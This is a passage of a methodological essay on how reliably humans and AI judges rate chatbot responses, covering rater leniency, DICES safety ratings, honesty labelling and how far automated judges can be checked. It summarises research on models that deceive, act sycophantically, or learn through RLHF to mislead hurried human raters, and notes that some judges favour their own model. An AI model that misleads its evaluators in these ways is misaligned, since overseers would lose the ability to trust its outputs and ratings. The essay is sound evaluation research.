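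Alpha is negative whenever the leniency variance is more than $K$ times the variance between responses, where $K$ is the number of raters. Suppose half the responses are slightly better than the rest, and three raters all notice. The first rater gives the better responses 5 and the others 4, the second gives 4 and 3, and the third gives 2 and 1. Alpha is −0.29 even though the raters order the responses identically.

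The published figures for boundaries fit this explanation. Variances of 0.10 for responses, 0.82 for leniency and 0.22 for the remainder reproduce both the ICC and the alpha almost exactly. They imply a consistency ICC of 0.10 / 0.32, or 0.31, so the psychiatrists tended weakly to rank the responses in the same order. Ranking responses on boundaries with a reliability of 0.80 would take nine raters, and the other 33 are needed to average out differences in leniency.

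Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the responses that A scored 4 for boundaries. But C's scores hardly depended on the response. C gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all responses, and to 89 per cent of those that A scored 3 or 5.

A gap in strictness can still come from values, as rater C's rule about disclaimers shows. Variance components describe the pattern of a disagreement but don't identify its cause. Here the rubric also contributed, because it required a clear statement of the chatbot's role for a 4 and described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A response that has no disclaimer but stays within its limits fits neither description. Rater A seems to have handled this ambiguity by scoring higher, and rater C by scoring lower.

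Raters would probably have agreed much more closely if they had answered separate questions on whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. Whoever wrote the rubric would then have to decide openly whether a disclaimer is necessary. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because raters might merely conform or have to give up a defensible position. That worry is fair for a question such as "how good are the boundaries?", but a psychiatrist can record that a disclaimer is missing without giving up any view on whether it matters.

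Experts in this field do agree on some things. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' VERA-MH study reached an alpha of 0.77 using a rubric of specific questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated 60 emotional-support responses had a weighted kappa of 0.80 for the factor "Soothe" and 0.40 for "Endorse".

Reporting agreement on ranking separately from agreement on score level would prevent much of the confusion. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares AI ratings with those of human experts using separate measures for ranking, agreement in level and systematic leniency.

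### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about which end of their two harm scales means more harm. In the rubric, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm, but in the results they treat high scores as more harm and conclude that C saw the responses as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did.

The psychiatrists almost certainly scored in the rubric's direction, since the screen showed them its descriptions beside each response. All three also averaged about 4 or more for severity, which on a reversed scale would implausibly mean that ordinary chatbot replies typically threatened major clinical decline or worse.

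If so, C was the most lenient rater on harm and the strictest on quality. C averaged 3.27 across the six quality factors and A averaged 4.14, but on the two harm factors C averaged 4.76 and A 4.33. This contradicts the paper's description of C as severe throughout, though C's standard may still be coherent, because a reply can be both harmless and inadequate. No single correction for strictness would work across all eight factors. An adjustment based on the pooled means would raise C's harm scores, which were already the highest.

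### DICES and its multilevel analysis

Three raters are too few to show whether disagreement is related to group membership. For DICES-350, part of the dataset described in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. They removed 19 for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe.

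Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". A third of the verdicts were unsafe, just over 60 per cent safe and the rest unsure. Agreement among all 123 raters was low, with an alpha of 0.241 (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, 2025). However, the average of 123 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.98 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

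The average of many raters' judgments can be reliable and still differ from another group's standard. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's label on 34 per cent of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the majority "safe". With 104 raters, the share of unsafe votes has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so sampling error can explain the disagreement only where the vote was close. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the majority verdict more certain but would not bring it closer to the experts' labels.

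*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined DICES-350 with another 990 conversations. The combined data came from 252 raters in the United States and India. The study used a multilevel model, which gives each rater and each conversation its own effect and estimates how ratings vary with ethnicity, gender, age and education.

In the simplest model, rater leniency accounts for nearly as much of the variance as the conversations do, about 28 per cent compared with 32 per cent on the model's underlying continuous scale. The remainder accounts for the other 40 per cent. These percentages are calculated from standard deviations that the tables seem to list in exponentiated form, since a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, appears there as 1.01.

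Ethnicity alone had no clear effect, but it mattered more in combination with gender. East Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were probably more likely to. Older raters rated fewer conversations unsafe, according to the coefficients and the paper's discussion, although a sentence in the results states the opposite.

### Groups explain little of the leniency

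In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted similar models to eight safety datasets. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the models reduced the variance between raters by about 5 per cent on average, and by 7.4 per cent for the 990 conversations in DICES. Adding the rater's cultural zone (such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe) instead also reduced it by about 5 per cent on average. Most differences in strictness are therefore between individuals within the same group, so a panel with the right demographic mix still needs many people.

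Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar result with two datasets of harmful language. When the model included an effect for each rater, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But some characteristics mattered for particular texts. For example, hateful words affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'.

That exception matters because two groups can differ little in overall strictness but a lot over particular items. For example, each might flag a third of a set of conversations but choose different ones. The 5 per cent figures cover only overall strictness, and a group's distinct reaction to one conversation is counted in the remainder.

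Saakyan and colleagues also examined individual items, counting one as culturally sensitive if its ratings suggested that most people in exactly one of four broad cultural groups would call it unsafe. In most datasets, about 10 per cent of items met this criterion, or about 3 per cent under a stricter threshold. Chance probably inflates these figures, because a group was included with as few as three ratings of an item. For example, if 40 per cent of people in each of two groups would call an item unsafe, and five people from each group rate it, this method will classify the item as sensitive about 27 per cent of the time.

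### One conversation and two groups

Homan and colleagues illustrate group differences with an exchange from DICES-350. The user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters.

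The standard error of the gap of 34 percentage points is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{25} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{23}} \approx 0.136$$

so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 60 points. There is probably a real difference, but it could be modest or enormous. The interval is also too favourable, because the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. If the two groups never truly differed, roughly five of 350 conversations would still show a gap this many standard errors from zero. The history of lynching is a good reason to expect a difference here, and a better one than the interval.

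To fix the gap within 10 points either way, an evaluator would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,(0.36 \times 0.64 + 0.70 \times 0.30)}{0.10^2} \approx 170$$

raters in each group. With five ethnic groups, that is 850 people for one conversation.

Comparing the groups' overall rates takes far fewer raters. The rater variance in the multilevel model implies that individuals' rates of calling conversations unsafe have a standard deviation of about 20 points. If everyone rates many conversations from a fixed set, about 30 people per group would be enough to estimate the difference between two groups' overall rates to within 10 points. DICES-350 nearly reaches that number, with 21 to 25 people in each of its four largest ethnic groups. An evaluator who suspects that groups differ over racial violence should therefore collect a few dozen conversations on the subject and compare each group's average rate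 across all of them.

Some of the disagreement may also come from confusion about the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that DICES raters had labelled the entire interaction, although the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's last response. In the lynching exchange, a rater who considers only the cheerful reply might well call it safe, while one who also considers the user's words might not. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

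### The objection to averaging

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging ratings erases legitimate views. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 and another gives it 2, the average of 3 is an "arithmetic compromise" that neither would endorse. They regard averaging as a policy decision about whose errors a system makes, although developers usually treat it as neutral statistics. Adding raters would make the average more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

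Generalizability theory estimates the average score that a population of raters would give, and the evaluator has to name that population. The theory does not make this average a correct answer. The average can be useful even if no individual rater would give that score, much as the average number of children per family is useful for planning schools. An evaluator who names "psychiatrists trained in the United States" gets an estimate of their average score, with a known error, and makes no claim about what patients think.

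Averaging scores often does not blend the behaviour that different raters want, which is another problem with the objection. Suppose C gives 5 to a reply with a disclaimer and 2 to one without, while A gives 4 to both. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring reply gets the one with the disclaimer, which both psychiatrists find acceptable.

When raters want incompatible things, adding more raters does not resolve their disagreement. If some clinicians think a chatbot should ask directly about suicide and others think it should not, the average favours the larger camp or the one that uses more extreme scores. The average also conceals the conflict, since an average of 3 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. An evaluator should at least publish the spread of scores.

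### Separate panels for separate groups

When the evaluator knows in advance which groups matter, she can treat them as a fixed facet and give each group its own panel of raters. A group's special reaction to a response then counts as signal, and only differences between people within a group remain as error. If group $g$ has $K_g$ raters and a weight of $w_g$ in the final score, the error variance of a response's score is

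$$\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2_{r,g} + \sigma^2_{e,g}}{K_g}$$

where the variances are for leniency and the remainder within the group. Without weights, the evaluator can report each group's score separately.

Raters can be grouped by clinical framework as well as by demographics. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their framework before they rate anything, then keeping each framework's ratings separate. This would need several psychiatrists per framework, since their study shows how easily one person's rule can be mistaken for a shared framework.

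*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate generated images. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images with their prompts, so each image received roughly one rating from each group. The design is sensible for comparing groups' average ratings, but it cannot show what young Black women, for example, think of a particular image.

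Testing demographic groups separately can change a study's conclusion. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether AI models could stand in for the DICES raters. Four models passed when the test used the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, because the other three failed with Latine raters. A model is also more likely to fail by chance when it has to pass 13 tests, so a failure in a single group is worth retesting with new raters.

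### Whose judgement counts

Statistical methods cannot determine how much weight each group of raters should get. In the lynching exchange, the expected unsafe vote would be 53 per cent on a panel with equal numbers of White and Black raters, but 42 per cent on a panel with five White raters for every Black rater. The majority verdict changes from unsafe to safe even though each group's rate of unsafe votes stays the same. A larger panel with the same mix would only make that mix's verdict more certain.

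An evaluator could also call a response unsafe if a majority in any one group objects. This protects minorities, but it requires a large panel from each group. Suppose 40 per cent of people in each of five groups object to a response, so no group has a majority against it. With five raters per group, at least one panel will still vote "unsafe" 85 per cent of the time. With 101 per group, this falls to about 10 per cent.

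The same choice arises among experts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians independently label the safety of 50 medical responses. All four AI judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, but the evidence that they were too lenient was weaker when the other clinician set the standard. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers might set different standards again. However precisely an evaluator measures each group's standard, they still have to decide which one the model must meet.

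## How reliably people judge honesty and truthfulness

An evaluator can check some ratings of truthfulness against the facts as well as against other people's ratings. Two clinicians who disagree about whether a chatbot should ask about suicide may both have a defensible view, but if they disagree about whether it gave the right dose of a drug, at least one of them is wrong. The evaluator needs to check the facts because raters who share a misconception will agree with one another.

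### What a rater can observe

A rater who has to say whether a response is "honest" could be making any of three judgements.

| Judgement | What the rater compares | What the rater has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | The statement and the world | The statement and good sources |
| Does the model contradict its apparent belief? | The statement and what the model answers or does elsewhere | The response plus other answers, reasoning or actions |
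| Does the response mislead? | The impression it leaves and the relevant facts | The whole response and the facts it should have conveyed |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores accuracy and honesty separately. It measures accuracy by comparing a model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief it expresses in reply to a separate prompt. Suppose a model playing a travel agent tells a customer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement counts as a lie if the model answers "Canberra" to a neutral question, but as an honest mistake if it answers "Sydney" there too. A rater who sees only the conversation with the customer can check that the statement is false but cannot tell whether it is a lie.

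Researchers can sometimes check honesty against a recorded action instead of a hidden belief. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), models chose between two actions and sent messages about their choice. A human rater read each message on its own and noted which action it announced, without having to guess at intentions. The researchers then compared the announced action with the one the model took. The labelling was still not trivial, as the rater and an AI model disagreed on 846 of the 12,960 messages. A second person labelled those 846 and sided with the first rater on 611 (72 per cent).

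A response can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, told annotators not to infer intent and to call a response deceptive if it leaves the reader with a wrong impression through false claims, omissions or one-sided presentation. In an example from *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote an advertisement for a college that has no elite partnerships. The model left this out and wrote that the college was "actively expanding". A rater can catch the omission only if she knows the college has no such partnerships.

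### Agreement on factual accuracy

People agree most when they can check an answer against something in front of them. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators checked answers from a system that retrieves documents and agreed on 95 to 100 per cent of items. *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models* reports intraclass correlations of 0.945 to 0.989 among three histology experts who scored AI models' readings of tissue images. Two graduate students who labelled 200 factual claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) agreed on only 73 per cent. If they called claims false at similar rates, their kappa was at most 0.46.

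*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) has the largest crossed design. Ten physicians each judged five AI answers to the same 200 exam-style questions, without discussing them or practising together. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. If we treat that as the reliability of one rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.83 for three physicians. Conditions were favourable, though, because the physicians saw a reference answer beside each question and the models were right between 18 and 66 per cent of the time, so there were plenty of correct and incorrect answers to tell apart. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.208 for ratings of question difficulty, which had no reference answer.

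Two other medical studies report an ICC of 0.64 for accuracy, but for different numbers of raters. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, 0.64 is the reliability of one rater, and the mean of all three raters reaches 0.84. In *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, 0.64 is the reliability of the mean of 26 raters, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.83. This implies a reliability of about 0.06 for a single anaesthesiologist, probably because few of them called any answer poor, so there was little difference between answers to detect.

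Raters tend to agree more about conclusions than about reasoning. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, weighted kappa across five models ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 for the accuracy of the conclusion and from 0.50 to 0.72 for the quality of the inference.

In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), two native speakers judged AI output on Persian idioms and agreed on 94 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 91.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's. *FFE-Hallu* argues from these figures that better models might be harder to check because their mistakes are subtler. The argument is plausible, but the figures barely support it. Kappa was instead lower for Qwen3 (0.58) than for GPT-4.1 (0.84), because most of Qwen3's outputs got the same label.

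### Agreement on deception and sycophancy

Agreement about deception can be high if the rater knows what the model was supposed to reveal. Cai and colleagues had two specialists in AI deception label 600 responses to scenarios that push a model to deceive, for example by inventing a health problem to excuse a celebrity's absence. Kappa was 0.836 for the responses and 0.870 for the "thoughts" in which the model described its view of the scenario. In the published examples, the prompt states the awkward fact, so the raters could see what a response left out.

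Education was the exception, with a fifth of the responses but 26 of the 49 disagreements, and a kappa of 0.554. About 43 per cent of the education responses were deceptive, so the rarity of deception does not explain the low kappa. Cai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from ordinary simplification for students. A rule about which omissions matter to a student might resolve that difficulty, but adding more raters would not.

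Other studies report agreement in a similar range, on tasks that differ a good deal:

- In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers agreed on 92 per cent of 50 responses in which they looked for models that had recognised a task as infeasible but hid it. They agreed on 90 per cent of another 50, where the question was whether the model had helped a user deceive someone else.
- In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified an AI agent's behaviour in 24 runs of a game. Alpha was 0.71 for the exact category and 0.76 for the broader choice between honest, mixed and deceptive.

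Agreement varies more widely for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), three authors labelled whether the model's answer and its reasoning were sycophantic in 200 outputs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for both judgements. When they labelled how the reasoning had drifted, kappa between pairs of them was only 0.35 to 0.46. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three of the five authors labelled each of 300 responses for whether it suggested that the user had done something wrong, and average agreement was 75.2 per cent. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) had three annotators judge separate aspects of 48 conversations. Alpha was 0.46 for whether the user had given a cue, 0.72 for whether the response had got worse in substance, and 0.67 for the final verdict.

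Most of these studies used two or three raters, too few to measure how much raters differ in leniency. Many of the raters were also researchers on the project, who probably apply their own rubric more consistently than hired raters would. The high figures are therefore good evidence that raters can agree, but they are a poor basis for a D study of a paid panel.

### When raters share a mistake

Suppose a response falsely states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and 80 per cent of the rater population accepts this. Majority voting, which reduces error when most raters are right, increases it here. A panel of three raters accepts the statement by majority 89.6 per cent of the time, and a panel of 21 almost always does.

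A hypothetical batch of 1,000 responses contains 100 such plausible falsehoods, 700 true responses and 200 blatant falsehoods. Ninety-five per cent of raters accept each true response, and 5 per cent accept each blatant falsehood.

| Raters per response | Majority accepts a plausible falsehood | Reliability of the mean rating | Majority verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.68 | 87.5% |
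| 3 | 89.6% | 0.87 | 90.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.91 | 90.5% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 0.98 | 90.0% |

As the panel grows, reliability approaches 1 but accuracy stays at about 90 per cent. Accuracy falls slightly for the largest panels because they no longer occasionally reject a plausible falsehood by chance.

In the terms of the theory, the variance between responses is

$$\sigma^2_i = \text{Var}(t_i + b_i)$$

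where $t_i$ is the score response $i$ would get if every rater knew the facts, and $b_i$ is the error that raters share about it. Both belong to the response, so both count as signal. An analyst with nothing but ratings can estimate the variance of the sum, but cannot split it.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the batch above, that chance is 10 per cent. If the shared influence makes people less accurate but still right more often than wrong, the majority still converges on the truth as the panel grows, but more slowly. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, allows that judges may agree because the current label is correct or because they share a bias, and it updates the probabilities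 of both together.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) noted that models' false answers often mimic popular misconceptions, which makes them more likely to deceive. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that crowd workers relied too much on a model's explanations when those explanations were wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback makes the problem worse. They gave 35 people three minutes each to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. People were wrong 41 to 43 per cent of the time before the model was trained and 58.5 per cent of the time after one version of the training, which is worse than guessing at random.

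Later work casts doubt on that increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training setup. When they corrected one of the experiments, they could not find evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism of the training also does not explain why hurried readers made so many mistakes before that training.

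In a more recent study of persuasion, Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive responses. In 78 per cent of comparisons, people were more inclined to follow the response that the model had reported being more willing to defend. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 60 pairs and nearly all had a single judge. In a separate task, people thought deceptive and non-deceptive responses sounded about equally confident, so tone would not have revealed the deception.

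### Known-answer items

To detect a mistake that raters share, an evaluator needs some items whose answers she knows by other means. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid such items among the claims. The researchers made false items by planting an error in a real sentence, such as by reversing cause and effect, so they only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. For true items, they chose narrow claims that they could verify against a citation. Known-answer items made up a quarter of the work, and the experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

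Working alone, the experts judged 60.8 per cent of the known-answer claims correctly. This figure can mislead because 120 of the 143 claims contained planted errors, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent. If the experts accepted 90 per cent of the true claims, they caught about 55 per cent of the planted errors. At those rates, they would judge about 81 per cent of claims correctly in a more ordinary batch, where 27 per cent are unsupported. Evaluators should therefore report the share of false claims that raters catch and the share of true claims they accept, as well as overall accuracy.

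The experts then reviewed AI agents' verdicts and evidence wherever an agent disagreed with the existing label. After three rounds their accuracy was 90.9 per cent. Some of the gain may come from extra time, since the reviews increased the experts' hours by about half. In the first round the experts accepted four-fifths of the corrections they needed, but an agent persuaded them to abandon a correct answer about one time in six. On 11 per cent of the claims both expert and agent were wrong, and none of those labels changed because the experts reviewed only disagreements. Stronger agents exposed some of these shared mistakes later.

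Estimating a catch rate of 55 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 95 false items. These should resemble the errors models make, but item writers who hold a misconception will not think to include it. Testing whether raters can detect deception requires scenarios where the researchers know the answer, either because they control the fact the model might hide or because they have a record of what it did. Published tests of human raters on such scenarios are much rarer than figures on rater agreement.

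### Time and expertise

In Wen and colleagues' study, three to five people had settled the answers for the passages without a time limit, so some of the errors of the three-minute raters were avoidable. Long sessions may also make raters less accurate. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that people judging news items improved over their first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30. These turning points need confirmation because the paper reports only 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, although at least five each would make 5,270 or more.

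Expertise helps when it covers the claim in question. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain when they lacked the knowledge to judge, and the physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. An abstention is more useful than a guess, particularly if everyone would guess the same way. But the evaluator should report the number of abstentions, because leaving out the difficult answers can make agreement look better than it is.

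### Sources as a facet

Whether raters may look things up is a condition of measurement, like the day or the prompt, and an evaluator can build it into a G study. The evaluator can follow the design of *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), in which crowd workers judged 374 news articles under three conditions: with no research, after searching for evidence themselves, or after reading links that other workers had found. Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement. In one of the research conditions, panels of 16 or more workers matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did.

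With $s$ for the source condition, a rating becomes

$$X_{irs} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_r + \nu_s + \nu_{ir} + \nu_{is} + \nu_{rs} + \nu_{irs,e}$$

The term $\nu_s$ is the general change in acceptance when raters have sources, and $\nu_{is}$ is the extra change for a particular response. Suppose sources alter the earlier batch like this:

| Responses | Raters who accept, no sources | Raters who accept, with sources |
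|---|---|---|
| 700 true | 95% | 97% |
| 200 blatantly false | 5% | 2% |
| 100 plausibly false | 80% | 30% |

Giving raters sources lowers average acceptance by only about four points, so sources look unimportant from $\nu_s$ alone. The interaction $\nu_{is}$ captures their larger effect on plausible falsehoods, where acceptance falls by 50 points. A single rater with sources is right 94.5 per cent of the time, which no number of raters without sources could achieve, and a majority of five with sources is right 98 per cent of the time.

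The evaluator should treat access to sources as a fixed facet and report the two conditions separately, because ratings with sources are the better estimate of whether a response is true, while ratings without them estimate how many ordinary readers it would fool. Raters can't forget what they have looked up, so each should either rate without sources first or rate in only one condition.

If all raters read the same source, an error in it becomes another mistake they share. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study all saw the same reference answer, so they may have agreed partly because they relied on it. An evaluator can test for this by giving half the raters the supplied source and asking the rest to find their own. Responses on which the two halves disagree should go to an expert.

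## How many human ratings are needed to check an automated judge

Evaluators increasingly have a language model rate most responses and pay people to rate a sample as a check. An automated judge can cost a small fraction of a cent per rating, so most of the money goes to human ratings. The number of human ratings needed depends on which of the judge's errors the evaluator wants to catch.

### The judge as one more rater

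Let $h_i$ be the average score that a large panel of people would give response $i$. The score from judge $j$ is then

$$X_{ij} = h_i + b_i + \nu_j + \nu_{ij,e}$$

Here $\nu_j$ is the judge's leniency compared with other judges, $\nu_{ij,e}$ is the remainder, and $b_i$ is the error that all the judges share about the response. If $M$ judges score every response, the error variance of their average is

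$$\text{Var}(b_i) + \frac{\sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_{ij,e}}{M}$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second part. If AI judges are also generally more lenient than people, the average of $b_i$ isn't zero. This doesn't show up in any variance, so detecting it requires human ratings or known answers.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* gives some evidence that AI raters share errors. The study created raters by combining 11 models with different instructions and answer formats, then had them screen 189 interviews for depression. When reasonably accurate raters all had to flag the same number of people, two raters disagreed with each other on 18 per cent of participants and with the participants' own questionnaires on 24 per cent. If their errors had been independent, two raters would have disagreed with each other on about a third of participants. Some of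 the raters' shared disagreement with the questionnaires may be due to noise in the questionnaires.

### Three judges on a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a G study of automated judges on AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Four chatbots each answered 36 prompts from 12 hazard categories, which gave 141 items after three refusals were dropped. Three judges labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is). The resulting 50,760 ratings cost about $12.

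The judges called items safe 94 per cent of the time. The interaction between item and judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance on the probability scale and 87 per cent on the log-odds scale. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5 per cent on the probability scale. Messing concludes that the judges disagree about which items are safe, not about the overall rate.

That conclusion should be applied carefully when harm is rare. Suppose three judges flag 3, 6 and 9 per cent of responses. Differences in their leniency account for less than 2 per cent of the variance in single labels, yet the third judge's harm rate is three times the first's. In the depression study, where scores varied much more, the choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variance and the interaction between patient and model only 8.1 per cent.

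The 44 per cent figure is also unstable. The interaction rose to 60.6 per cent with three frontier models as judges, while the original three judges gave 23.8 per cent in the same comparison, about half the main estimate. The small effect of wording is a lower limit, because a language model wrote the five versions as paraphrases of one instruction. In the depression study, reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

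Messing's D study predicts how the error in the benchmark's average would change:

| Change to the design | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Twice as many items | Error variance falls by 38.7% |
| One judge instead of several | Error variance rises by 106% |
| Three judges and three wordings instead of one of each | Standard error falls by 49%, at 9 times the cost |
| Five wordings and eight repetitions as well | Standard error falls by a further 3%, at 120 times the cost |

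Doubling the number of items halves the part of the error variance that depends on items, so that part must be about 77 per cent of the total. Adding items would not reduce the other 23 per cent. If the second row compares one judge with three, similar reasoning attributes 53 per cent of the error variance to judges. Going from three judges to six would then cut the error variance by about a quarter.

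These gains are cheap, since a design that costs nine times as much as the simplest one costs only about 30 cents. But Messing's formula treats the judges as fixed and leaves out their leniency, so it gives the error only for these particular judges. An evaluator who might switch to another judge should add the leniency term, $\sigma^2_j/M$.

Leniency is the easiest of these errors to correct with human labels. In the depression study, researchers used 40 labelled participants to reset each AI rater's cut-off so that it flagged about the right share of people. Average accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and disagreement between raters fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Using 80 labels didn't reduce disagreement further. The remaining disagreement was over individuals, which moving a cut-off cannot fix.

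### Checking a judge against noisy people

Messing also compared AI judges with people. Nine coders judged which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, but the average of all nine coders had an ICC of 0.85. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost exactly that:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.38}{1 + 8 \times 0.38} = 0.85$$

A judge that perfectly reproduced the coders' consensus would correlate at only √0.38, or 0.62, with a single coder, because it could not predict that coder's personal errors. Its correlation with the nine-coder average could reach √0.85, or 0.92. An evaluator who checked the judge against only one coder could therefore reject an excellent judge.

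For the real judges, a single combination of judge, wording and temperature matched the coders' majority on 76.3 per cent of responses on average, ranging from 66 to 84 per cent. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80 per cent. The gain is less than two responses out of 50, so it is weak evidence that averaging makes judges more accurate.

A harder test comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model played users with psychiatric vulnerabilities in conversations with nine chatbots. An automated judge scored the chatbots' replies from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful). To check the judge, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, and 104 of these exchanges had ratings from at least two doctors.

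Two doctors' ratings of the same exchanges correlated at 0.41, while a doctor's ratings and the automated judge's correlated at 0.49. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were "at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment".

The noise in a doctor's rating lowers both figures, and Spearman's 1904 correction can remove it. If a doctor's errors are unrelated to the judge's score, then

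$$r_{\text{judge, one doctor}} = r_{\text{judge, consensus}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{two doctors}}}$$

The judge's correlation with the consensus of many such doctors is therefore 0.49 / √0.41, or about 0.77. A single doctor's ratings correlate with that consensus at √0.41, or 0.64, and the average of two doctors' ratings at 0.76. On these figures, the judge predicts the consensus about as well as the average of two doctors' ratings does.

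The estimate is rough. With 104 exchanges, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation between doctors runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1. If the 488 ratings had covered 244 exchanges twice each, the margin on the correlation would have been about 0.10 instead of 0.16. A team that wants to know how good its judge is should use more of its ratings for second opinions than this team did.

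### Why beating one person is a low bar

By the formula, the judge agrees with a doctor better than another doctor does whenever its correlation with the consensus exceeds $\sqrt{r_{\text{two doctors}}}$, which is 0.64 in this audit. This threshold falls as doctors agree less with each other. If two doctors correlated at only 0.10, it would be 0.32, and a judge that explained a tenth of the variance in the consensus would agree with a doctor as well as another doctor does.

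The correlations also don't measure leniency, because the researchers subtracted each doctor's average before calculating them. A judge that scored every reply three points too low would have the same correlation of 0.49. The researchers also chose roughly equal numbers of exchanges at each of the judge's ten score levels. This was a sensible way to cover the scale, but it probably makes the judge's correlation higher than it would be in a batch where most replies are safe.

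The doctors' consensus can also be wrong. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of them named psychiatry. A psychiatrist on the research team scored 270 whole conversations, and the ICC between his scores and the judge's was 0.73. But he had also helped design the simulated users, so this agreement is better evidence that the judge follows the team's idea of harm than that the idea is right.

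Agreement between automated judges doesn't show that they are accurate either, because they may share errors. Two judges from different companies correlated at 0.91 on whole conversations, which Weilnhammer and colleagues take as a sign that the choice of judge hardly matters. But if each correlated with the clinical consensus at 0.77 and their errors were independent, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.59. The 0.77 comes from single exchanges, so the comparison is inexact, but shared error probably explains at least part of the gap. Judges also made an error that was not shared, scoring replies from their own exact model 0.9 points less concerning than other judges did. The main analysis avoided such pairings, as any comparison of models should.

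### A test for replacing raters

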